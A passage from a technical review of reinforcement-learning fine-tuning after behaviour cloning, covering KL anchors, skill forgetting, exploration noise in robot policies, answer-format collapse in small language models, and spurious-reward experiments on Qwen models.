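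The KL penalty replaced the usual entropy bonus. Before an agent has learned which actions are valuable, an entropy bonus pushes it towards random key presses. Random play almost never succeeds in Minecraft, where collecting even a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row. The KL penalty instead pushes the agent to act like a human player.

Baker and colleagues found that a high coefficient kept the agent from optimising the reward, while a low one didn't protect its skills. They therefore started at 0.2 and multiplied the coefficient by 0.9995 after every iteration, reducing it to about 0.027 after 4,000 iterations. In the three-action example, the same change would raise the optimal probability of G from 71% to 96%.

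After about 1.4 million episodes, the agent crafted an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%. Without the KL penalty, the agent's progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and it obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which it could already obtain before reinforcement learning.

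The researchers attribute this to forgetting. They think that while the agent practised chopping logs, it lost skills such as crafting a wooden pickaxe before it could discover their value. This is plausible, but the versions with and without the anchor also used different learning rates. Without the anchor, the agent didn't even learn to collect logs at the standard rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, so the team tried five rates and used the best, $3\times10^{-6}$. They suspect that the anchor also prevents harmful updates early on, when the value function is still untrained. They ran each version once and did not test an entropy bonus on the cloned agent, so the result doesn't show that an anchor works better than a bonus.

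The anchor also could not supply a skill that the clone hardly ever used. The agent that started from the general clone, which had learned from all the videos, learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never to smelt iron, probably because the clone almost never smelted iron even when it had the materials. The more successful agent started from a clone that was trained further on videos of the early game before reinforcement learning.

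Optimising for the nearest reward also makes the next one harder to reach. The quickest way to collect cobblestone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, leaving the crafting table behind. But the next item, a stone pickaxe, requires a crafting table. The final agent learned to return to its crafting table.

Ramrakhya and colleagues tested the same method on their house-searching robot, using PPO and 20,000 demonstrations. The fading KL penalty, with the value function's weights initialised at zero, raised success from 52.0% to 59.7%. They had reached 61.9% by training the value function first, with no anchor. Some of an anchor's benefit may therefore come from limiting the damage from poor advantage estimates.

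### Forgetting what lies further on

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) examines how fine-tuning destroys skills. It divides a task's states into close ones, which the agent meets from the start, and far ones, which it reaches only after doing well in the close ones. A policy cloned from demonstrations may initially be able to act well in both. Training on the close states changes the shared weights, which also changes the agent's behaviour in the far states, where it isn't yet receiving rewards that could correct the damage. By the time the agent reaches the far states, it may have to relearn how to act in them.

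The same spillover between states made the robot in the earlier example go forward at doorways. There it spread a habit from the prior, whereas here it erases good behaviour that came from the prior. An anchor is a much better remedy for losing good behaviour than for spreading a habit.

The main test was NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The starting policy was trained to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, on 115 billion steps of its play. This clone scored about 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Fine-tuning with an asynchronous version of PPO made it worse, and it did not recover. Adding a forward KL penalty, computed on the states the agent visited during training, raised the score above 10,000, twice the previous record for a neural network. The agent also explored deeper levels, in a pattern closer to AutoAscend's.

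A penalty computed only on visited states does not directly preserve the policy's behavior in states the agent has stopped reaching. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore also tried storing states from the first stage of training and applying the KL penalty there. In NetHack, this worked less well than the penalty on visited states, but still helped. It worked better in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they trained the starting policy only on the later rooms, then fine-tuned it on the whole game using PPO with a novelty bonus. Applying the penalty to stored states from the later rooms let the policy learn the early rooms without forgetting the later ones. The penalty on visited states failed completely because it made the agent imitate the old policy in the early rooms, where that policy had never been trained.

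The same held for a simulated robot arm that had to complete four tasks in a row and could already do the last two. With stored states, it completed all four 80% of the time, while ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. This experiment used soft actor-critic, which, unlike PPO, reuses old experience. An anchor is therefore useful only in states where the old policy is worth copying.

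### What sets the entropy of a continuous action

A robot arm chooses how far to move each joint, so its action is a set of real numbers. A common policy outputs a mean $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$ for each number and samples from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. The entropy of each number is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

The entropy of a one-dimensional Gaussian depends only on its standard deviation. A standard deviation of 1 gives 1.42 nats, 0.1 gives −0.88 and 0.01 gives −3.19. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions and has no lower limit, so a value of zero doesn't mean that the action is certain. The values also change with the units of the action, which makes comparisons between robots unreliable.

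Collapse here means the width shrinks before the mean reaches a good action. If a better action lies 0.5 from the mean, a policy with a width of 0.25 samples an action at least that far away 4.6% of the time. With a width of 0.1, the chance is less than one in a million.

Narrow clones cause a further difficulty for anchoring. The KL divergence between a new Gaussian policy and the clone is

$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

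where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ belong to the clone. If both widths are 0.1, moving the mean by 0.1 costs 0.5 nats. If both are 0.01, the same move costs 50 nats. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by fixing a reference policy's means at a level that earned 60% of the best possible performance and changing only its width. As the width approached zero, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or stopped. A clone that is too sure of itself can therefore make anchoring unusable even when its average actions are reasonable.

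Many newer robot models use flow policies, which, like diffusion policies, turn random noise into an action step by step. Such a policy can represent several ways of doing a task, but it has no parameter that directly sets how much its actions vary. To apply PPO, developers commonly add fresh noise at each step, which also lets them calculate the probability ratio. The amount of noise is then a separate setting that they can fix, train or control.

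### Robot models that lose tasks

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, Octo-small, separately on ten simulated tasks from MetaWorld, with no entropy bonus. Supervised training on ten demonstrations per task gave an average success rate of 70%. Plain PPO averaged 24% and never succeeded on five of the tasks, including closing a window, which the supervised model did every time.

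Their own method reached 93%, more than supervised training on 100 demonstrations (89%). It combines PPO with behaviour cloning on a changing set of examples. The set starts with the ten demonstrations and grows to include any successful attempt by the robot that is no longer than the longest demonstration. Training starts as pure cloning, and the weight on PPO then rises gradually.

The robot also dropped some of the demonstrator's habits. To open a window, the supervised model first moved its arm up, then down and forward. The fine-tuned model went straight to the handle and needed about half as many steps. This was possible because the set of examples changed. On a pushing task, fine-tuning with the original demonstrations alone improved performance little, and adding the robot's own attempts without restriction lowered it by about 10%.

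The gap between 24% and 93% probably overstates the benefit of cloning. Wang and colleagues describe plain PPO as using no additional demonstrations, so it may have started from a weaker policy. It also lacked the gradual introduction that protects against an untrained value function. *MimicBot* (Pezzotti, 2021) had already combined cloning with A2C, a simpler policy-gradient method, to avoid "policy collapse" in an agent that won a competition in a fantasy football board game.

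Cloning the agent's own behaviour can also cause a collapse. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that lose access to their demonstrations when fine-tuning begins. It uses three algorithms that learn a value for each action (IFQL, FQL and QC), not PPO. In IFQL, a flow policy proposes several actions and the robot takes the one with the highest estimated value. Many such methods keep cloning throughout fine-tuning to hold the policy near the data, but without the demonstrations, the only data left to clone are the robot's own recent actions.

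The three-action example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the clone proposes four actions at a time and the value estimates rank S highest because they do not yet reflect G's true value. The agent takes S whenever at least one of the four proposals is S, which happens $1 - 0.4^4 = 97\%$ of the time. If the clone then learns to imitate those choices, its probability for S rises from 60% to 97%, and its probability for G falls from 10% to under 2%. The chance that G appears among four proposals drops from 34% to 7%, so the agent would rarely be able to choose G even if its value estimates improved.

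Freezing the clone breaks this cycle. The value estimates keep improving, but the range of proposals stays the same. Across 35 simulated tasks with three random seeds each, freezing improved all three algorithms substantially. Changing the weight on cloning to anything between a tenth and ten times the default did not prevent the collapse. The timing mattered as well, as the final success rates on two groups of tasks show:

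| Cloning stops after | Moving two cubes | Ant playing football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

With a Gaussian policy instead of the flow policy, freezing did not help and performance fell to nearly zero. A single bell curve provides too few distinct actions. FQL, which trains a separate network to act, also failed when Islam and colleagues removed the link between that network and the frozen clone.

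These results are compatible with the success of Wang and colleagues, who started with a set of real demonstrations and added only attempts that succeeded quickly, whereas Islam and colleagues' robots imitated whatever they had recently done. PPO has no frozen set of actions to fall back on, so the closest equivalent is a KL penalty towards a fixed clone rather than one that the developer keeps updating.

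### When the noise stays constant and the skills disappear

In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) used PPO to train a flow model called SmolVLA on seven household tasks at once. They compared three ways to set the exploration noise, with three random seeds for each, and counted a task as collapsed if its success rate fell below half of the cloned model's.

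| Noise | Overall success in three runs | Runs with a collapsed task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.25 | 32%, 47%, 51% | 2 of 3 |
| Learned by a network | 32%, 17%, 26% | 3 of 3 |
| Set by a controller | 59%, 56%, 59% | 0 of 3 |

The controller lowers the noise to 0.12 in familiar situations where success looks likely, and raises it to as much as 0.42 in unfamiliar situations where success looks unlikely. The noise averaged about 0.24, nearly the same as the fixed setting. In the two runs with usable records, the controller used more noise on the tasks that had been hard for the clone.

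One run ended with four of its seven tasks collapsed even though the injected noise was held constant. A policy can therefore lose skills even when the noise that drives its exploration doesn't fall. Using less noise didn't reliably prevent this, since a fixed level of 0.15 preserved every task in one run but lost two in another.

None of the nine runs beat the cloned model, which succeeded 65% of the time, so the controller only limited the damage. With three runs per setting, the difference in how many runs had a collapse could be due to chance ($p = 0.40$ for controlled against fixed noise). On eight tasks from other benchmarks, the controller did not clearly improve results, and it did worse on two of them.

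Low numerical precision seems to have restrained all the runs. The robot's weights were stored in a 16-bit format, which rounds away very small changes, and 96% of the weights in the part that generates actions did not change over three consecutive iterations. When Yardımcı and Çoğurcu kept a more precise copy of the weights at the same learning rate, three of seven tasks collapsed with the controller and all seven with fixed noise. They ran each setting only once. Rounding may have kept the policy near its demonstrations more effectively than any deliberate measure in the experiment.

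### Extra holes in circuit boards

The clearest evidence that an anchor preserves a habit comes from software that draws the wiring of circuit boards. In *CADET*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) cloned a policy from 100,000 automatically generated demonstrations, then fine-tuned it using PPO with a reverse KL penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) and no entropy bonus. The policy chooses where to draw each copper track and when to add a via, a plated hole that carries a track to another layer. Vias are sometimes necessary, but the reward subtracts 0.2 for each one.

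The demonstrations used too many. On 88 boards that the search program behind them could complete without errors, it used an average of 6.0 vias, while human designers used 3.9. The team then tested the trained policies on 141 other boards designed by people, with four random seeds for each version:

| Policy | Boards completed without errors | Vias per board |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 43.1% | 11.9 |
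| Cloned, then PPO with the KL penalty | 67.2% | 10.4 |
| Cloned, then PPO without it | 64.0% | 7.7 |
| PPO from scratch | 38.0% | 4.8 |
| Human designers | 100% | 6.6 |

PPO removed about a third of the vias without the penalty and only about an eighth with it. The penalty may have helped the policy complete more boards (67.2% against 64.0%), but the confidence intervals overlap. The policy without the penalty scored slightly higher on the measure of board quality that the reward is based on, 109.1 against 107.2.

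PPO did not amplify this habit in either version. The reward penalised each via directly and immediately, so the policy could learn that vias lowered the reward without first discovering a rare alternative. The shortcut S is harder to remove because it earns a positive reward and is bad only compared with G.

Some of the extra vias may also have been useful. Song and colleagues point out that every demonstration ends with a complete board, so the cloned policy keeps working on difficult connections that a policy trained from scratch would abandon. That persistence probably explains part of the increase in both completion rate and via count. The KL penalty applies to the whole distribution of actions, so it cannot preserve the persistence without also preserving the unnecessary vias.

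## Small language models that settle on one style of answer

A language model's habits include its style of answer. Given an arithmetic word problem, it may write a short program or explain the steps in English, and either can lead to the right number. The model learns these styles in pretraining, which trains it to predict the next token in a large body of text. Pretraining is therefore behaviour cloning, with the writers of the text as demonstrators. Developers rarely publish that text, so it is usually hard to tell where a style came from.

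Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, got around this by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on text they had chosen. Nearly all the models learned from mathematical documents and code, plus some mixture of three collections of solved problems:

| Collection | Problems | Solutions written by | Form of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | A Python function with a fixed name |
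| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral-8x7B | Code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama 3.1 405B | English, with the final answer in a box |

The researchers used a text search to identify both code formats and counted everything else as English. They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. They did no separate supervised fine-tuning, so the pretrained model served as the cloned policy.

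### One format takes over

A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections at first answered in all three formats. Within the first of ten passes through the training problems, it switched to the TinyGSM format for almost all its answers. Its accuracy rose fastest during this switch.

By the end of training, pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, was much higher, and the most frequent answer among 64 attempts was right about 5 percentage points more often than before. But pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell slightly late in training.

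This run used a KL coefficient of 0.001. With a coefficient of 0.01, the TinyGSM style still dominated, but the model kept giving some answers in English. Pass@1 ended at a similar level and pass@64 did not fall, so the stronger penalty preserved some variety without visibly reducing accuracy. Removing the penalty gave much the same results as a coefficient of 0.001.

PPO also amplified details that have no effect on correctness. TinyGSM programs contain a comment that repeats the question. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone at first varied the quotation marks around this comment, then settled on one kind during PPO. The reward is the same for both kinds, so the preference must have come from chance or a link with some other feature of the answer.

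### Does the commonest format win, or the most accurate?

Two runs with 150-million-parameter models test both possibilities. For one, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on TinyGSM and four passes through OpenMathInstruct1. The model gave 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Within the first epoch of PPO, the TinyGSM format became dominant.

In the other run, the researchers doubled OpenMathInstruct1 to eight passes. The starting shares were similar, and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but this time the OpenMathInstruct1 format took over. Overall accuracy dropped during the change and fell further near the end of training. The researchers call this "a failure mode of RL fine-tuning".

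A larger model, with 1 billion parameters and pretrained on all three collections, ended up answering in English, although English had been its least common format and answers in the TinyGSM format had been more accurate.

| Model | Most common at the start | More accurate at the start | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150M, eight passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |
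| 1B, all three collections | One of the code formats | TinyGSM | English |

Accuracy is a better guide than frequency to which format a model settles on, since most of the 150M runs ended with the format that was most accurate after pretraining. There are exceptions to both. The eight-pass model did not settle on its most accurate format, the four-pass model did not settle on its most common one, and the 1B model settled on a format that was neither.

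In theory, training should always converge on the most accurate format. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) proves this for a tabular policy trained with exact gradients and no KL penalty, assuming each reasoning pattern's success rate stays fixed. If the model's average accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best, the best one takes over quickly. If the second-best pattern is also above average, as S is in the three-action example, it grows at first and can delay the best pattern's takeover for a very long time.

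The length of the delay depends mainly on the combined share of all patterns except the second-best, divided by the share of the best. This ratio is 6 in the slow example that Chen and colleagues give. For TinyGSM in the eight-pass model, it is about (0.28 + 0.10)/0.28, or 1.4, so any delay should have been short.

The three-action arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. If the 10% of answers in neither code format are always wrong, the OpenMathInstruct1 format must be at least 92% as accurate as TinyGSM to gain on it at the first update. Even then, the gain would be temporary, like the early rise of S.

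The KL penalty cannot explain the result either. With a coefficient of 0.001, the formula for an anchored policy implies that a prior of 62% against 28% can offset an accuracy difference of only 0.08 percentage points. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because GRPO produced the same two winners from the same two pretrained models.

The format a model settles on must therefore depend on more than each format's starting share and accuracy. It may also depend on how fast each format improves. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 1B model can solve problems in English better than a small model can, and it did end with higher accuracy than the 150M model trained on the same data. Faster improvement doesn't explain the eight-pass model, whose accuracy fell. The extra repetition may have made the OpenMathInstruct1 format easier to reinforce in that model, so that an update on one problem carried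 over more strongly to others, but nobody has tested this.

The accuracies may also be misleading, because Zhao and colleagues measured each format only on the answers where the model chose it. Suppose both formats solve 60% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. If easy problems make up three quarters of the TinyGSM answers but only one quarter of the OpenMathInstruct1 answers, the measured accuracies will be 50% and 30%, even though neither format is better.

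Chen and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after PPO on arithmetic puzzles and harder mathematics. They gave each model the beginning of an answer in a particular pattern and let it finish. PPO made the models use patterns with higher success rates more often, but the success rate of a given pattern often barely changed.

### GRPO and expert iteration

GRPO also led to a single format in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but less smoothly than PPO. In one run, English answers seemed about to become dominant until the model suddenly switched to TinyGSM's format and its accuracy briefly collapsed. The eight-pass model's accuracy also collapsed and never recovered. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.01 preserved other formats under PPO but not under GRPO. The researchers think this is because GRPO applies the penalty in the loss, while PPO applies it in the reward.

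Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, in which the model generates 64 answers to each problem and is then trained to imitate the correct ones. After three rounds the formats had shifted only slightly, and accuracy was well below PPO's. One model pretrained on eight passes of TinyGSM reached about 60% on GSM8K with PPO but stayed below 45% with expert iteration. Each round restarted from the original pretrained model, which they think slowed the shift.

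Another likely reason is that expert iteration throws away wrong answers. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out what GRPO does to any feature of an answer, such as its format. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers to a problem are correct, and the feature appears in $k^+$ of the correct answers and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of the answers that contain the feature gives

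$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

GRPO therefore makes a format more likely if it is more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. For example, five of eight answers might use the OpenMathInstruct1 format and three the TinyGSM format, with two correct in each. The OpenMathInstruct1 format then makes up half of the correct answers and three quarters of the wrong ones, so GRPO makes that format less likely. Imitating these four correct answers would bring the two formats to equal shares but would not reduce the OpenMathInstruct1 share below half.

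Imitation can still lead a model to use only one style of answer if the selection is repeated enough times. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict whether the product of 50 values, each +1 or −1, is +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples showed every intermediate product, and the rest gave only the final answer. The models learned the long method well, but their short answers were right only half the time, the same as guessing.

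If a model imitates its own correct answers, and a share $p$ of its answers are long, the next round's share is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The odds of a long answer double each round, so the share of long answers rises from 25% to 40%, 57%, 73% and 84%. Long answers start as the minority and become the majority because they are correct more often. The same shift occurred with GRPO and REINFORCE.

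Tsilivis and colleagues also found that accuracy can jump while the share of long answers changes gradually. They tested with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The model's answers were no better than guesses until the share of long answers passed one third, and then they were all correct. Zhao and colleagues also used greedy decoding for pass@1, so a sudden gain in pass@1 may come from a modest change in the underlying probabilities.

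When GRPO started too early in pretraining, the share of long answers grew, but the model sometimes failed to learn the task.

### When each problem gets the method that suits it

GSM8K contains only one kind of problem, so a single format might suit nearly all of it. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used two kinds of problem that call for different methods. An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a series of operations and asks for the result. An inversion problem gives the result and asks for the starting number. The arithmetic wraps around at 11, and made-up symbols replace the digits so that the model cannot rely on arithmetic it already knows.

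A model can reason forwards, applying the operations in order, or backwards, undoing them from the end. Both methods can solve both kinds of problem, but forward reasoning is much easier for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions that used forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a random choice between the two. They then applied GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 to longer problems, using three random seeds. Accuracy on the longer problems was:

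| Methods in the worked solutions | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Before GRPO, the model that had learned both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of GRPO, it learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. It also got better at carrying out each method, but more slowly. Models that had learned only one method never acquired the other, and they made almost no progress on the kind of problem suited to the missing method.

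Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that this routing explains why reinforcement learning seems to amplify certain ways of reasoning. They repeated the GRPO stage with evaluation problems making up 50%, 75% and 90% of the training set. In each case, the share of forward reasoning matched the share of evaluation problems, and accuracy was nearly perfect.

Both entropy and action shares can be misleading here. A model that chooses between two methods at random has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which falls to nearly zero once it always picks the right one. With a balanced problem set, the overall share of forward reasoning stays at 50% throughout. When 90% of the problems are evaluation problems, that share rises from 50% to 90%, as it might if the model were forgetting how to reason backwards.

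Routing could explain the four-pass model in *Echo Chamber* if TinyGSM was the best format for almost every problem in GSM8K. But it does not explain the eight-pass model, whose accuracy fell as one format took over.

Successful routing also depended on the training settings. At five times the usual learning rate, the two-method model's reward ended at 54% instead of 97%. That is close to what the single-method models earned, so the model may have settled on one method for everything. Doubling the KL coefficient brought the reward back to 96%, but doubling both the KL coefficient and the number of answers per problem did not.

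### Separating useful selection from harmful amplification

Whether a takeover by one style does harm depends largely on whether the model can fit its method to the problem. Suppose forward reasoning solves all evaluation problems and no others, backward reasoning solves all inversion problems and no others, and 90% of problems are evaluation. A model that picks between the two at random on each attempt scores 50% on pass@1 and 99.9% on pass@10. If it switches to forward reasoning everywhere, pass@1 rises to 90%, but pass@10 falls to 90% because the model never solves an inversion problem. A model that picks the right method for each problem scores 100% on both.

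Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a general version of this trade-off. If a model applies the same mixture of strategies to every problem, and each strategy can solve some problems that no other can, then any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. The loss disappears if every problem has its own policy and training follows the exact gradient. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot expand what a model can solve without such a loss, but this conclusion depends on the shared mixture. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' two-method model improved on both kinds of problem.

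Several observations would help to distinguish useful selection from harmful amplification:

- Have the model answer the same problems in each format, as Chen and colleagues did. Selection is useful if the winning format is more accurate on the problems where it replaced another.
- Change the mix of problems after training. If the model has learned routing, the shares of its methods will change with the mix. If one method has taken over, they will hardly move.
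- Compare success problem by problem before and after training. A higher average can hide problems that the model no longer solves.
- Ask for the losing method explicitly. A model that has merely stopped choosing a method should still be able to use it.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, used prompts to check whether other methods were still available. They trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two related algorithms, and two versions of GRPO with penalties for departing from a reference policy. In all five cases, accuracy dropped sharply after a long period of improvement, and distinct methods had become harder and harder to elicit.

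One remedy gives the model several suggested methods for each problem during training and stops its use of any one from growing much faster than its use of the others. This raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over standard training methods. The gain suggests that losing methods had hurt accuracy, although suggestions from another model may also help in other ways.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training concentrates almost all probability on one strategy for each problem. This is not necessarily harmful, since a model that chooses the right strategy for each problem does the same. Real models may keep more variety than the theorem implies. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) grouped the answers to 50 training prompts by the structure of their reasoning and found two to four stable groups for most prompts.

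Chess makes the comparison easier because a program can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning and trained them on puzzles with GRPO. They tested whether GRPO only sharpens the policy by raising every probability to the same power and rescaling. Under that rule, the most likely move would always become more likely. The rule described the average trend but fitted only moderately well, and the power varied widely between positions.

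On easy puzzles, GRPO mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard ones, it raised some correct moves from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model had ranked highly from the start. Both changes became more common as puzzles got harder. This may explain why pass@1 rose throughout training while pass@16 hardly changed for the larger models.

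### Behaviour that was rare or absent before

Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a useful behaviour that the model produces too rarely. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned to produce it reliably. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. A reward for partial matches can solve this problem by giving credit for attempts that come closer to the target.

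Reinforcement learning can also combine familiar steps into new ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, for example replacing "ae" with "c" and then "bc" with "a". They then used GRPO to reward it for reducing long strings to a given letter. Some strings needed more steps than the length limit allowed, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step.

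On the two hardest groups of problems, the pretrained model found no solution in 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts by using valid shortcuts that had never appeared as single steps in pretraining. Training the model to imitate its own successful answers worked less well. This training also produced many invalid shortcuts, because an answer can contain a wrong step and still end with the right letter.

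These results are evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only reweights complete solutions the model already had. They are consistent with the requirement that the model sample an action before training can reinforce it, because 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve without shortcuts. The model could discover a shortcut on one of those problems and then use it on problems where the ordinary steps would not fit. In *Echo Chamber*, by contrast, every format that became dominant was already in the pretraining data.

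## Random rewards and the rise of code-style answers in Qwen models

In *Echo Chamber*, correct answers received higher rewards than wrong ones, so the reward always had some influence on which format became dominant. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed that influence by training a Qwen model with GRPO and giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. For reasons researchers disagree about, the model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, and a style of answer it already tended to use became more common.

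### Rewards by coin flip

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning. Nothing runs the code, so the model also writes the output it predicts. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning and count an answer as code reasoning if it contains the word "python". Before reinforcement learning, 65.0% of the model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, met this criterion.

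They trained copies of the model with five different rewards and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The majority-vote reward went to whichever answer the original model had given most often in 64 attempts. The incorrect reward went only to answers that matched a wrong majority answer, and the format reward went to any answer with something in a box.

| Reward | Answers with code at step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Gain after 300 steps |
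|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 49.4% | |
| Correct | 47% | 78.2% | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | 72% | 76.4% | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect | 86% | 73.6% | 24.1 points |
| Format | 93% | 71.4% | 13.8 points |
| Random | 82% | 65.0% | 21.4 points |

Random rewards raised the share of code-style answers more slowly than the other rewards did, but the share eventually reached 95.6%. With correct rewards, the share also rose at first, before falling below its starting level as the model got better at answering in ordinary language.

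Rewarding answers at random with a probability of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or even 0.001 produced similar gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a reward, but when one answer in a group is rewarded, GRPO's scaling gives it an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26.

The code habit explains part of the gain in accuracy. At the start, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) If those two accuracies had stayed the same while the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%, overall accuracy would have risen from 49.4% to 59.5%, about half of the observed gain.

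That estimate assumes that code causes the higher accuracy, but the model might write code more often on easier problems. To check, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose by 15.0 points. When they combined the faulty rewards with a ban on code, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward helped as much as before on MATH-500. Code is therefore one of several sources of improvement. Another is less repetition, since a reward for avoiding repeated strings also raised accuracy.

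The starting score depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same project, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, nearly as much as the 21.4-point gain from random rewards.

### The same rewards on other models

Random and incorrect rewards rarely helped models outside the Qwen family. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 models stayed about the same or got worse, and OLMo2 improved significantly only with correct rewards. Within the Qwen family, random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B less than they helped the larger model, and the improvement came later.

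The models also differed in how often they wrote code before training and whether it helped:

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

OLMo2-7B and the two instruction-tuned Llama models never wrote code. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, did worse when it wrote code, and useful rewards made it do so less often. Problems on which it switched from code to ordinary language accounted for 93.9% of its gain. Amplifying a model's usual style can therefore raise or lower its score, depending on how well that style works for the model.

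A habit can also spread while accuracy collapses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing "python". The model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker.

### How clipping could favour common tokens

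Without clipping, random rewards should have no effect on average. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, and a random reward doesn't depend on the answer's content, so it is equally likely to push any token's probability up or down. Individual updates still change the policy, but in no consistent direction.

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping supplies a direction. In their setup, each batch of 1,024 answers provides eight updates. At the first update, every probability ratio is still 1, so clipping does nothing. By the later updates the policy has moved, and some ratios may have left the permitted range of 0.8 to 1.2. Two things can then happen:

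- If a token's ratio is above 1.2, clipping removes the upward push from rewarded answers. The downward push from penalised answers remains, so on average the token's probability falls back.
- If the ratio is below 0.8, clipping removes the downward push and leaves the upward one, so on average the probability recovers.

The clipping range is proportional to the token's original probability. A token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping cuts its gradient. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit has no effect on it or on any other token that starts above 0.833.

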